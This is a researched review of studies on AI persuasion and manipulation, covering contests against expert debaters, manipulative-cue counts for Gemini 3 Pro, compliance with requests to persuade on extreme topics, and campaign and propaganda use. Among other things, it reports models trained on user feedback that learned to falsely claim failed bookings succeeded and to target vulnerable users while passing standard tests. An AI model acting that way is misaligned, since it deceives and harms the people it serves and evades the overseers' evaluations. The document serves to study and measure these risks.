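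| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Persuasive effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8 hours of paid research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

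The debaters moved opinions nearly twice as far as the random laypeople, so skill clearly matters among people. But the AI's effect was about 13 points, over 50% larger than the debaters'. If expert human performance were a natural limit on persuasion, as the evolutionary argument for limits suggests, no system could have beaten it by so much.

None of the human persuaders seems to have been as good as the AI. The researchers estimated a separate effect for each persuader in the first two experiments, and the highest was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's average in the same analysis. That method pulls extreme results towards the group average, so it understates the effect of an exceptional persuader. Without this adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's average, when about 16 would be expected by chance if everyone were as good as the AI. However, the debaters held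 only about 18 conversations each, which is too few to identify an exceptional persuader with confidence.

The AI's lead was larger among people who initially agreed less. It was 8.7 points for those a quarter of the way up the range of initial opinions and 3.7 points for those three-quarters of the way up. Some of this difference may be because people who already agree have less room to increase their agreement.

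The format probably handicapped some of the professionals. Canvassers usually work face to face but had to type here, which may be why they did no better than the selected laypeople. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-generated text out of the human conversations, and human persuaders could not start typing until the other person had replied. A real campaigner could paste in a prepared answer within seconds. The persuaders were also strangers to their listeners, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the AI's lead may not hold against persuaders the listener already knows and trusts, such as a friend or a doctor.

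### Coaching the debaters and slowing down the AI

The second experiment tested whether the debaters could catch up with the AI. Forty-three of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see how persuasive each of their earlier conversations had been. They could also see what the AI would have written in their place at any point in an old transcript.

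Coaching made the debaters write more like the AI. Their messages became 19% longer and their conversations contained 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasive effect reached 9.7 points, the highest of any human group, but the AI still led by 4.1 points. The debaters improved on their own earlier results by about 1 point, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have helped.

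Slowing down the AI had a much larger effect. In the first experiment, debaters had written 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds, whereas the AI wrote 294 words and began replying in less than a second. The researchers now made a version of the AI wait about 92 seconds and write about 51 words. Models are bad at keeping to a word limit, so the researchers reset the limit each day:

*new limit = (debaters' average − p × AI's average so far) ÷ (1 − p)*

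Here *p* is the share of the planned conversations already finished. If the debaters averaged 51 words and the AI had averaged 61 by the halfway point, the new limit would be (51 − 0.5 × 61) ÷ 0.5, or 41 words, which would bring the AI's final average back to 51.

With these restrictions, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The AI's advantage over experts therefore seems to come from how much it can write in the time available. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

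Such a lead depends on the setting. Saying 294 words at a normal pace takes about two minutes, and few listeners would put up with that, so the AI might have little or no advantage over an expert on the phone. But the restricted AI still matched some of the best debaters in the world after they had trained against it. An AI system can also hold thousands of these conversations at once, so even a slow and brief one could have far more opportunities to manipulate people than any human, who can hold only one at a time.

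### Do facts explain the lead?

Hackenburg and colleagues think volume matters because more text carries more facts, which fits the link between claim density and persuasion in their earlier experiments. Restricting the AI cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. People also rated it about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned. Ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood fell by only 6 or 7 points, and people found the restricted AI more human-like. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

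The disappointing result of coaching also fits this explanation. The restricted AI made about a third as many claims and lost 4.2 points of persuasive effect. If persuasive effect rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, at the rate this loss implies, the debaters' 54% increase in claims should have added about 1.6 points, which is well within the margin of error of their measured improvement.

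But the same curve does not fit another comparison. The debaters made about 1.6 more claims per conversation after coaching, which implies a rise from roughly 3 to between 4 and 5. The restricted AI made about 12. The curve predicts that the coached debaters would be 3 or 4 points behind the AI, yet the two were equally persuasive. The debaters may have chosen their claims better, or the number of claims may partly be a proxy for something else.

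The researchers also compared people and AI after adjusting statistically for the number of claims. People were 0.9 points behind when the analysis excluded the restricted AI and 1.4 points ahead when it included it, but neither difference was significant. This is what they would expect if the number of claims explained AI's lead. However, as in the earlier experiments, the researchers did not randomly assign the number of claims, and longer replies may persuade for other reasons. A better test would give people replies of equal length with different numbers of factual claims.

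The explanation also does not establish whether the claims were true. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less so. At 37 claims in 14 minutes, a reader would see a new one about every 23 seconds.

### From opinions to actions

People who are persuaded about a policy may not act on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14,779 UK adults and real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and pig welfare. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could go to a separate page and sign with their name and email address. Talking to a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

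The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signatures was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect positive one.) Giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for increasing support for a petition, but it came last of the eight for signatures, adding 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would sign added 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies added 23.7.

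These correlations are very imprecise because there were only eight strategies. A correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, which makes a relationship harder to detect. There is stronger evidence that the two effects fell on different people. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. An AI can therefore change what people do without changing their minds, and a test that records only opinions would miss that effect.

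The difference matters when AI competes with experts, because the AI's advantage in arguing about policy seemed to depend on information. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The 18 human persuaders came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. They competed against Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

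People who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than a control group that had chatted about something else, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The first version of the paper put these effects at 17.2 and 6.4 pence. In that earlier analysis, the AI persuaded 6 more people in every 100 to give something than the canvassers did, and those who gave donated about 13 pence more.

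Donors rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques the researchers asked about, although its instructions covered only one. Its largest advantage was in helping people plan how to act. We can learn little from these ratings about how the AI persuaded them, because it may have used all seven techniques, or donors who enjoyed the conversation may have given it high marks for everything.

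Linch objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may not generalise to real donations, and the money was a bonus people had just received. The result is still useful because the canvassers faced the same small stakes and knew the cause well. It shows that the AI's lead can extend to actions, but not that a system's ranking on opinions predicts its ranking on actions. If a new model changed opinions no better than the last one, its developer could not assume that it was no better at getting people to hand over money.

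### Effects after five to ten months

In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again. For the policy experiments, this was typically 5 to 10 months after the conversation. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. The human persuaders' effects had also faded substantially. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and the original conversation no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

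The researchers had not planned this follow-up, and people who answer a survey months later may differ from those who do not. But Hackenburg and colleagues also saw fading after one month in their 2025 study. The effect of the conversations about conspiracy theories, by contrast, lasted at least two months. The effect of debunking may last longer because it removes a specific reason for a belief, while people continue to hear both sides of an argument about pensions or the monarchy.

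A single conversation seems to have a modest lasting effect on most political opinions, even with the most persuasive system tested. But many people talk to a chatbot every day, and these experiments did not test whether repeated conversations would maintain or increase the effect. Fading also does not reverse the donations people made to the charity or remove their signatures from the petitions.

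### Manipulation on request

None of these contests measured how inclined the models were to manipulate, because the researchers set the models' aims. In the quiz, Liu and colleagues told the models to argue for the wrong answer about half the time, and the models' safeguards did not stop them from doing so. In the petition experiments, the researchers told the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade anyone. Many philosophers consider that kind of concealment essential to manipulation.

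Some of the petition strategies also resembled manipulative cues. One prompt told the model to stir up moral outrage, and another told it to make people imagine how they would feel if they failed to act. Whether this counts as manipulation depends on the case. Outrage at a real injustice can be reasonable, and someone who imagines regretting a decision may be thinking about it more carefully. Under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, such an appeal is manipulative when it is likely to impair the person's judgement. The petition researchers did not score the conversations for that.

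## Tests of how often models try to manipulate

Akbulut and colleagues counted how often Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues, which the persuasion contests did not measure. Their Google DeepMind study consisted of nine experiments with 10,101 people and used only that model.

Each experiment covered one country (the UK, the US or India) and one of three domains. In public policy, people considered an issue such as police use of live facial recognition. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects. Everyone rated their view before and after, then had chances to act on it.

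The researchers randomly assigned about a third of the participants to read the one-sided cards. Another third talked to Gemini 3 Pro when it had only a covert goal, such as winning them over to a policy, and the rest when it also had an explicit instruction to use manipulative cues. There were eight of these:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear that exaggerate or invent a danger
- false promises
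- false urgency or scarcity
- pressure to conform
- blaming or disparaging another group ("othering and maligning")
- casting doubt on the person's own perception or memory
- casting doubt on the people and institutions around them, such as the news media.

The AI judge checked every reply from the public policy experiments for these cues. It was 94.8% accurate on clear examples that outside experts had labelled, but it matched human labels only 57.3% of the time on a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. People found these cases difficult too. When experts reviewed a small sample, their agreement with the judge was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and their agreement with laypeople was slightly below 0. The count of cues therefore depends heavily on the judge's threshold for marking one.

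### More cues, similar outcomes

Gemini 3 Pro used at least one cue in 30.3% of its replies when told to use them, and in 8.8% when given only the covert goal. The table compares these rates with what people did in the public policy experiments.

| | Cards only | Covert goal | Told to use cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a manipulative cue | – | 8.8% | 30.3% |
| People who moved much further towards a side they already leaned to | 47% | 55% | 56% |
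| Initial opponents who changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| People willing to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| People willing to donate | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Using cues more than three times as often made no significant difference to any of the four outcomes, but a modest difference is still possible. Among initial opponents, the results are compatible with anything from about 3 points fewer changing sides to about 9 points more.

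In finance and health, explicitly telling the model to manipulate sometimes made it more effective. The share of people who strengthened their view rose from 42% to 49% in finance and from 50% to 59% in health, and the share who switched supplements rose from 41% to 55%. The other five comparisons in these domains showed no significant difference. The researchers had checked the judge only on public policy conversations, so they did not count cues in finance or health. The study therefore does not measure propensity in either domain.

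Manipulation may not explain the health result. People who talked to the model when it had only a covert goal were less likely to strengthen their view than people who read the cards (50% compared with 58%), and they rated the model as repetitive and not very knowledgeable. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safeguards on health topics may have made the model stick closely to the information in its instructions. The explicit instruction may have helped partly by making the conversation livelier.

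In the public policy conversations, people were more likely to change their beliefs when the model disparaged another group or cast doubt on their environment. They were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to guilt or fear. These cues are only correlated with the outcomes, and the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting. The researchers also did not correct for the number of tests. Eight cues and four outcomes allow up to 32 correlations, of which one or two would look significant by chance alone.

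These results complicate the simple model of expected harm, which depends on the success rate of manipulation attempts. The study measured the success of whole conversations, in which most replies contained no cue. Multiplying the 30.3% cue rate by the 49% who changed sides therefore would not give the share of people manipulated.

A single rate for all cues is also too crude if some cues work better than others. A better version of the model adds up the harm from each kind:

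*expected harm = opportunities × sum over cues of (rate of use × chance of success × harm per success)*

Suppose a model appeals to guilt in 6% of a million conversations and disparages another group in 2%. If appeals to guilt succeed 1% of the time and disparagement succeeds 5% of the time, the model manipulates 600 people through guilt and 1,000 through disparagement. If its successor appeals to guilt in 2% of conversations and disparages another group in 6%, with the same success rates, it manipulates 200 and 3,000. The overall rate of attempts is still 8%, but the number of people manipulated doubles from 1,600 to 3,200.

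### The rate without a covert goal

The 8.8% figure comes from conversations in which Gemini 3 Pro had a covert goal, so it doesn't measure how often the model manipulates people spontaneously. Akbulut and colleagues also ran conversations with simulated users, and the judge found cues in 1.9% of replies when the model was told only to help the user reach a decision. With simulated users, the model used cues in 22.3% of replies when it had a covert goal and 64.5% when it had the explicit instruction, both higher than the rates with people. If the rate without a covert goal were also lower with people by a similar proportion, it would be a little under 1%.

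Some or all of the 1.9% of replies that the judge flagged could be false alarms. Its accuracy, precision and recall on the clear examples imply that it wrongly flagged nearly 5% of the clean ones. Its false alarm rate on ordinary conversation must be lower, since it flagged so few replies, but the true rate of manipulation could still be far below 1.9%. The most common cue in these conversations was casting doubt on the person's environment, which can be good advice, as when a model warns that a news source is unreliable.

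### Agreeing to persuade people of harmful things

People can also use a model to manipulate others, so it matters whether the model complies with requests to persuade people of something harmful. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) says that Google DeepMind's study left out dangerous topics such as terrorism and child safety, which the company tests separately.

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, tested these topics with the Attempt to Persuade Eval. It covers 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories that range from harmless facts to conspiracy theories and extreme harms such as mass murder and human trafficking. For each statement:

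1. The researchers told the model to persuade a user that the statement was true.
2. GPT-4o played a user who disagreed.
3. Another copy of GPT-4o judged whether each of the model's replies was an attempt to persuade.

A simulated user made it possible to test topics that would be unethical to try on people. The judge agreed with human labels 84% of the time overall and 77% on extreme topics. Four other judge models gave fairly similar results for GPT-4o on extreme topics, with attempt rates from 56% to 65%.

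Every model tried to persuade the user of harmless statements, and most also tried with conspiracy theories. On extreme topics, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried in about 30% of cases and GPT-4o in 59 out of 100. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for direct help with the acts in those 100 cases, it refused every time. Its safeguards seem to have been much better at preventing it from helping someone commit a crime than from persuading someone to commit one.

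A small student replication, Begmuratov's *Reproducing FAR.AI's Study on LLMs*, also found high rates for conspiracy theories. It tested four models with publicly available parameters on 100 conspiracy statements, and the models attempted persuasion on 85 to 100% of the statements.

These percentages measure how often models comply with harmful instructions more than how inclined they are to manipulate. Compliance still matters for the expected-harm model because it determines how many attempts a propagandist or fraudster can make.

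### Comparisons between model generations

The Google DeepMind study tested only one model, so it cannot show whether manipulation is becoming more common. Kowal and colleagues repeated their test with newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (2026). The table shows how often models attempted persuasion on extreme topics.

| Developer | Earlier model | Late-2025 model |
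|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: about 60% | GPT-5.1: near 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4: about 30% | Claude Opus 4.5: near 0% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 35% | Gemini 3 Pro: about 90% |

The newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic are much more capable than the earlier ones but try to manipulate less often, so greater capability does not have to bring greater willingness to manipulate. Part of the improvement may be a response to the test. FAR.AI, the research organisation behind it, reports in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro made far fewer attempts to manipulate after it disclosed its results to their developers. This is better news if the developers fixed a general weakness than if they mainly fixed what this test measures.

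The 90% figure for Gemini 3 Pro is for low reasoning, where the model does little intermediate working before it answers. With high reasoning, the rate fell to about 25%. Removing two sentences from the prompt, including one telling the model to persuade "as if your life depends on it", lowered the 90% rate to 75%. Successive versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, released within three months in 2025, differed by about 50 percentage points on some extreme topics. A developer who assumed that a new version would behave like the last could have been badly wrong in either direction.

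Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) compares Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Pro on both propensity to manipulate and efficacy. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often, both when told to persuade with manipulation as an option and when told only to help a simulated user decide. A study of 610 people found no significant difference in how far the two models changed beliefs and behaviour. Propensity therefore rose without a measurable change in skill, which is almost the reverse of the case where skill grows and propensity stays the same.

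Kowal and colleagues dispute the second half of that result. They point out that the odds of people changing sides, relative to the control group, were more than twice as high for Gemini 3 Pro as for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that the margins of error were too wide for even this difference to be significant. They conclude that Gemini 3 Pro is most likely both more willing to manipulate and more effective at it. The data lean that way, but the wide margins make the study weak evidence about skill in either direction.

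The same report describes an outside test in which Gemini 3 Pro rarely gave overtly harmful responses to about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalisation and threats to democracy. That result is hard to reconcile with a 90% attempt rate unless the wording of the request matters a great deal, as it did for GPT-4o. According to the commentary *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google ran its safety tests on the next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but released only a brief summary of the results.

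Models may not have a single tendency to manipulate that developers can track. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, measured manipulation by six leading models in 13,590 scenarios across six settings, from negotiations to tasks that models carried out as agents. They ranked the models from most to least manipulative in each setting. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. The estimate is rough because it covers only six models, but if some models were generally more manipulative than others, the rankings should have been much more alike.

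When models had a reason to misrepresent what they would do in future, manipulation depended mainly on their instructions and on strong incentives, but when they had a reason to misrepresent a fact, it depended mainly on how difficult the task was. If models misrepresent facts when they are struggling, a more capable model might do so less often on the same tasks. But people tend to give more capable models harder tasks, which could cancel out the improvement.

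Comparisons over several years also need a judge that can detect manipulation by the newest models. *CogManip* (2026), a test of 13 models from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-5.4, uses GPT-4o as both the simulated user and the judge. Using one judge for every model makes the scores comparable, but GPT-4o dates from 2024 and may miss subtler manipulation by a model from 2026.

### Does training for success increase manipulation?

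Training could raise both a model's persuasive skill and its tendency to manipulate if it rewards the model for getting its way, because the reward is the same whether the model succeeds honestly or not. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. The model talked to simulated users, who gave it a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers then trained it to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and repeated the cycle several times.

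In one setting, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the failure, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another setting, users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking, and the model learned to leave out the risks. Leaving them out made users much more likely to go ahead, so the training increased both how often the model misled people and how often it succeeded.

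The model also learned to target vulnerable users. In a therapy-like setting, the researchers made only 2% of users vulnerable. These users would reward the model for encouraging a harmful habit, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in these users and gave the other 98% appropriate advice. It could still pick out the vulnerable users when their descriptions did not say they were gullible. This is close to the fixed rule discussed earlier, under which a model manipulates only where manipulation is likely to work.

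Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language mostly failed to detect the harmful behaviour. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training improved the scores but did little to reduce the behaviour. The researchers also used another model to filter out harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the trained model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but made it more likely to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

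All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed the vulnerable ones to reward bad advice. The experiment therefore shows that training can teach a model to find and exploit such users if they exist, but it doesn't measure how many real people would give this kind of feedback. The exact number matters less because the model learned to exploit vulnerable users even when they were only 2% of the total.

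In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used two methods to train two models, each with about 8 billion parameters, to win over simulated audiences as salespeople, election candidates or social media users. They used another model to check the results for misrepresentation, disinformation, populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour. These rose in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. In a test with real people, participants preferred a trained model's sales pitch to the original's in 520 of 925 cases (56%), so at least some of the improvement in skill was real.

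Some of the percentages sound more alarming than they are. One method increased misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches by 57%, but only from 0.91% to 1.43%. With one pitch for each of the 1,024 products in the test set, that is a rise from about 9 misleading pitches to about 15, which could easily be chance. The increase in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from 1.66% to as much as 4.79%, is harder to dismiss as chance.

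Success and dishonesty did not always rise together. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won hardly any more customers. Llama's social media posts became more popular and contained less disinformation, with the rate falling from 7.78% to 5.53% under one of the methods. The relationship probably depends on whether misleading people helps with the task; a salesperson with an excellent product, for example, can do well by describing it accurately.

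Hackenburg and colleagues similarly found that selecting replies for persuasiveness made Llama models more persuasive and slightly less accurate. Together, these experiments suggest that rewarding successful persuasion often increases a model's tendency to manipulate as well as its skill, at least in small models with simulated audiences. The results for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 suggest that other training can make a model less willing to persuade people of extreme things while its general abilities improve. Because training can push the tendency either way, it is unlikely to stay constant from one generation to the next unless a developer measures it and works to keep it down.

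### What a result of zero can rule out

Suppose a developer tests a new model in 10,000 conversations and finds no manipulation at all. The true rate could still be above zero. If the model attempts manipulation in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing none in 10,000 is (1 − *p*)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰. The highest rate that the test cannot rule out with 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

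*(1 − p)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 10,000 = 0.03%*

If a test finds no manipulation attempts in 10,000 conversations, the upper limit on the true rate is about 300 attempts per million conversations. This follows from the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at about 3 ÷ *n* after *n* trials with no events.

The same clean result is less reassuring for a more skilled model. The table shows how many people could be manipulated per million conversations if the true rate were at the 0.03% limit. It also shows how many clean trials a developer would need to rule out more than 10 people being manipulated per million conversations.

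| Success rate of attempts | People manipulated per million conversations | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6 | 6,000 |
| 20% | 60 | 60,000 |
| 50% | 150 | 150,000 |

A tenfold increase in persuasive skill requires ten times as many trials without manipulation for the same assurance. A developer who keeps the test the same size therefore accepts more risk with each more persuasive model, even if every model gets a perfect score.

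The calculation assumes that the judge catches every attempt. If the judge misses half of them, the limit doubles to 600 attempts per million. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Running 100 prompts 100 times each gives 10,000 conversations but reveals little about how the model would respond to other prompts.

Most importantly, the test users have to resemble the real ones. If a model targets only a vulnerable 2% of users, as in Williams and colleagues' experiment, a test without such users will miss the manipulation, however large the test is. A representative test of 10,000 conversations would include about 200 with vulnerable users, so finding no manipulation would rule out only rates above 1.5% among them. If all 10,000 conversations were with simulated vulnerable users, the same result would rule out rates above 0.03%. But to run that test, the developer would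 have to know in advance which people the model had learned to exploit.

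## Evidence of AI persuasion outside the laboratory

If the persuasive skill that language models show in experiments carried over to public life, how visible it would be depends on how many people talk to them. For an election, the calculation is:

*average shift in the electorate = share of voters who talk to the AI × persuasive effect on those who do*

If 1.7% of voters reply to a campaign's chatbot and each moves 10 points towards its candidate, the electorate moves by 0.17 points on average, which no opinion poll could detect. If half of all voters replied, the shift would be 5 points and easy to detect. The absence of a visible shift is therefore strong evidence against the existence of a persuasive system with a huge audience, but almost no evidence against one that few people talk to.

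### Advertising in the 2026 midterms

Most of the known AI spending in the 2026 US midterm elections bought advertisements rather than conversations. By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project (2026), which tracks political advertising, had found at least 164 ads made or enhanced with AI, with just under $80 million spent on them. The total had reached $137 million by mid-October, according to its *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). After the election, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) put the total at $187 million. The total for the 2024 elections was only about $50,000, according to Shuham's *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (2026).

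These figures are too low, because the researchers find AI ads through news coverage, disclaimers and visible signs of AI, and so miss ads that pass for ordinary footage. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a study in which more than 70% of AI campaign videos had no disclaimer. Even so, $187 million is less than 3% of all political ad spending, which had reached $7 billion by late October (Wesleyan Media Project, *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races*, 2026).

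About 90% of the AI ads came from Republican-affiliated groups, and Republicans lost heavily. The usual verdict is the headline of NPR's post-election report, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026), although Republican strategists said that campaigns were still learning how to use AI. Tadepalli adds that if AI messages had changed minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

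The election results and the polling error are weak evidence about the effect of AI ads. The president's party usually loses ground in midterm elections, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the ads. In the Texas Senate race, pro-Republican advertisers accounted for about two-thirds of ad spending in late October and the Democrat, James Talarico, still won, but few people would conclude from this that advertising has no effect.

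Polling errors of several points are common and can arise because some kinds of voters are less willing to answer surveys, or because pollsters misjudge who will turn out. These ads had also been running for months, and polls already include anyone they persuaded before the interview. A half-point effect would be undetectable within a four-point error in either direction.

The ads may also have provoked a backlash. Talarico was a frequent target of deepfakes (AI-made footage of things a person never said or did), and responded with an ad attacking Republicans for using AI. Another Talarico ad, about data centres, was labelled "Made by humans, not AI". If some voters believed the deepfakes and others turned against the party behind them, the effects could cancel out in the result.

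The experiments in which AI beat expert persuaders tested conversations, whereas a video ad cannot respond to a viewer's objections. The model that generated the ad's images may also have had no part in choosing its argument. A failed ad is evidence about the campaign's message and about synthetic video, but only weak evidence about how persuasive a chatbot would be.

### Chatbots that text voters

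Some campaigns used AI in a way much closer to the experiments. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes chatbots that use campaign-approved material to text with voters, record what they care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who used them, was personally against AI but wanted more voters to feel that the campaign was listening.

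Most people who received these texts ignored them. Tadepalli reports that one campaign told CBS News that 1.7% of the voters it targeted responded, and that 10 to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. Vector Political, which sells AI texting, also gave its figures to NPR for WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, and Defend Our Courts, which supported Chris Taylor for the Wisconsin Supreme Court, gave its figures to Wisconsin Public Radio.

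| Organisation | Sent | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A midterm campaign | Not given | Not given | 1.7% of people |
| Vector Political | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 conversations | About 1% of texts |
| Defend Our Courts | Texts to over 1.1 million people | Over 10,000 people | About 0.9% of people |

Vector Political says 5 to 10% of people respond. That is compatible with the table if each person received about five to ten texts, since a rate per text is lower than a rate per person. The company also has an interest in making the technology sound successful.

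These figures measure replies, not persuasion, and some of the people who replied may have been supporters with a question about polling stations. If a campaign texted a million voters, 1.7% replied and 15% of those had a long conversation, there would be 2,550 long conversations. If one in ten of those won a vote, the campaign would gain 255 votes, enough to matter in a very close local race but too few to detect in a statewide result.

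A campaign could measure the effect properly with a randomised experiment. If it texted only a random half of its list, 98% of that half would never talk to the chatbot. Detecting a gain of 0.17 percentage points in support for the candidate would take roughly 1.4 million people in each half. The campaign could run the experiment far more efficiently by waiting until someone replied and then randomly choosing whether the chatbot discussed the candidate or an unrelated subject. Both groups would then contain only people who answer such texts, and about 400 people in each would be enough to detect a 10-point gain.

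The cost of reaching people also reduces AI's financial advantage. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of getting people's attention, AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. At those prices, $187 million would persuade 2.5 to 3.9 million voters, but only if campaigns could find enough additional people willing to talk without the price rising, which is doubtful given the response rates.

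### Influence operations and their audiences

Governments that run covert propaganda campaigns also struggle to find an audience. OpenAI's first report on such operations, published in May 2024, covered five that had used its models. OpenAI rated none of them above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for posts that stay within one community on one platform, to 6, for operations that provoke a policy response or violence. Tadepalli points out that some of the operations used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

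Later reports describe operations that were better organised but still reached small audiences. Anthropic reported in April 2025 that a commercial operation had used Claude to run more than 100 fake social media personas. Claude wrote comments and decided when each persona should like, share or reply to a post. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, yet none of their posts went viral. Anthropic thought the operation resembled state-linked campaigns but could not confirm that a state was involved.

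In February 2026, OpenAI reported that the user of an account linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit progress reports, which described work by hundreds of people with thousands of fake accounts. OpenAI learned about much of this activity only through these editing requests.

The Breakout Scale measures how far a message spreads, not whether anyone believes it. For most propaganda the two are closely related, since a post can't persuade people who never see it. But the operation that Anthropic found sought steady contact with real users rather than viral posts, and such an operation would score low even if it was working. Developers also see only what people do with their own models, so an agency that runs an open-weight model on its own computers will not appear in any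 of these reports. The most careful operations are probably also the least likely to be caught.

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examined a website with ties to Russia before and after it began using OpenAI's models to write articles. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and people in a survey experiment found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. In the simple model of expected harm, AI increased the number of opportunities while the chance of success stayed about the same.

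### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

The most striking evidence of AI persuasion in ordinary online life comes from an unpublished experiment. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly posted well over a thousand AI-written comments on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to any reply that changes it.

The researchers randomly assigned posts to three kinds of reply. In one, the model saw only the post. In another, it also received the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a second model had inferred from their earlier posts. The third used a model trained on comments that had won deltas. According to a draft of the results, the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the usual human rate. Linch reports that this put the AI at the 98th percentile of real users.

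The accounts also used invented identities. Linch lists a rape victim, a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Inventing an experience is deception when that experience is a reason to believe the speaker, even if the rest of the argument is sound. The researchers share responsibility for the lies, because they told the models that users had given informed consent and that there was no need to worry about ethics, and a person checked the comments before they appeared. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how often a model would lie without such instructions.

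When the researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in April 2025, the moderators complained to the university. Users had not agreed to take part, the forum banned undisclosed AI content, and some people had discussed painful experiences with a machine that claimed to have had similar ones. The researchers replied that a university committee had reviewed the plan, that the subject was important and that telling users would have made a realistic test impossible. The university issued a warning to the lead researcher, Reddit threatened legal action and the researchers agreed not to publish.

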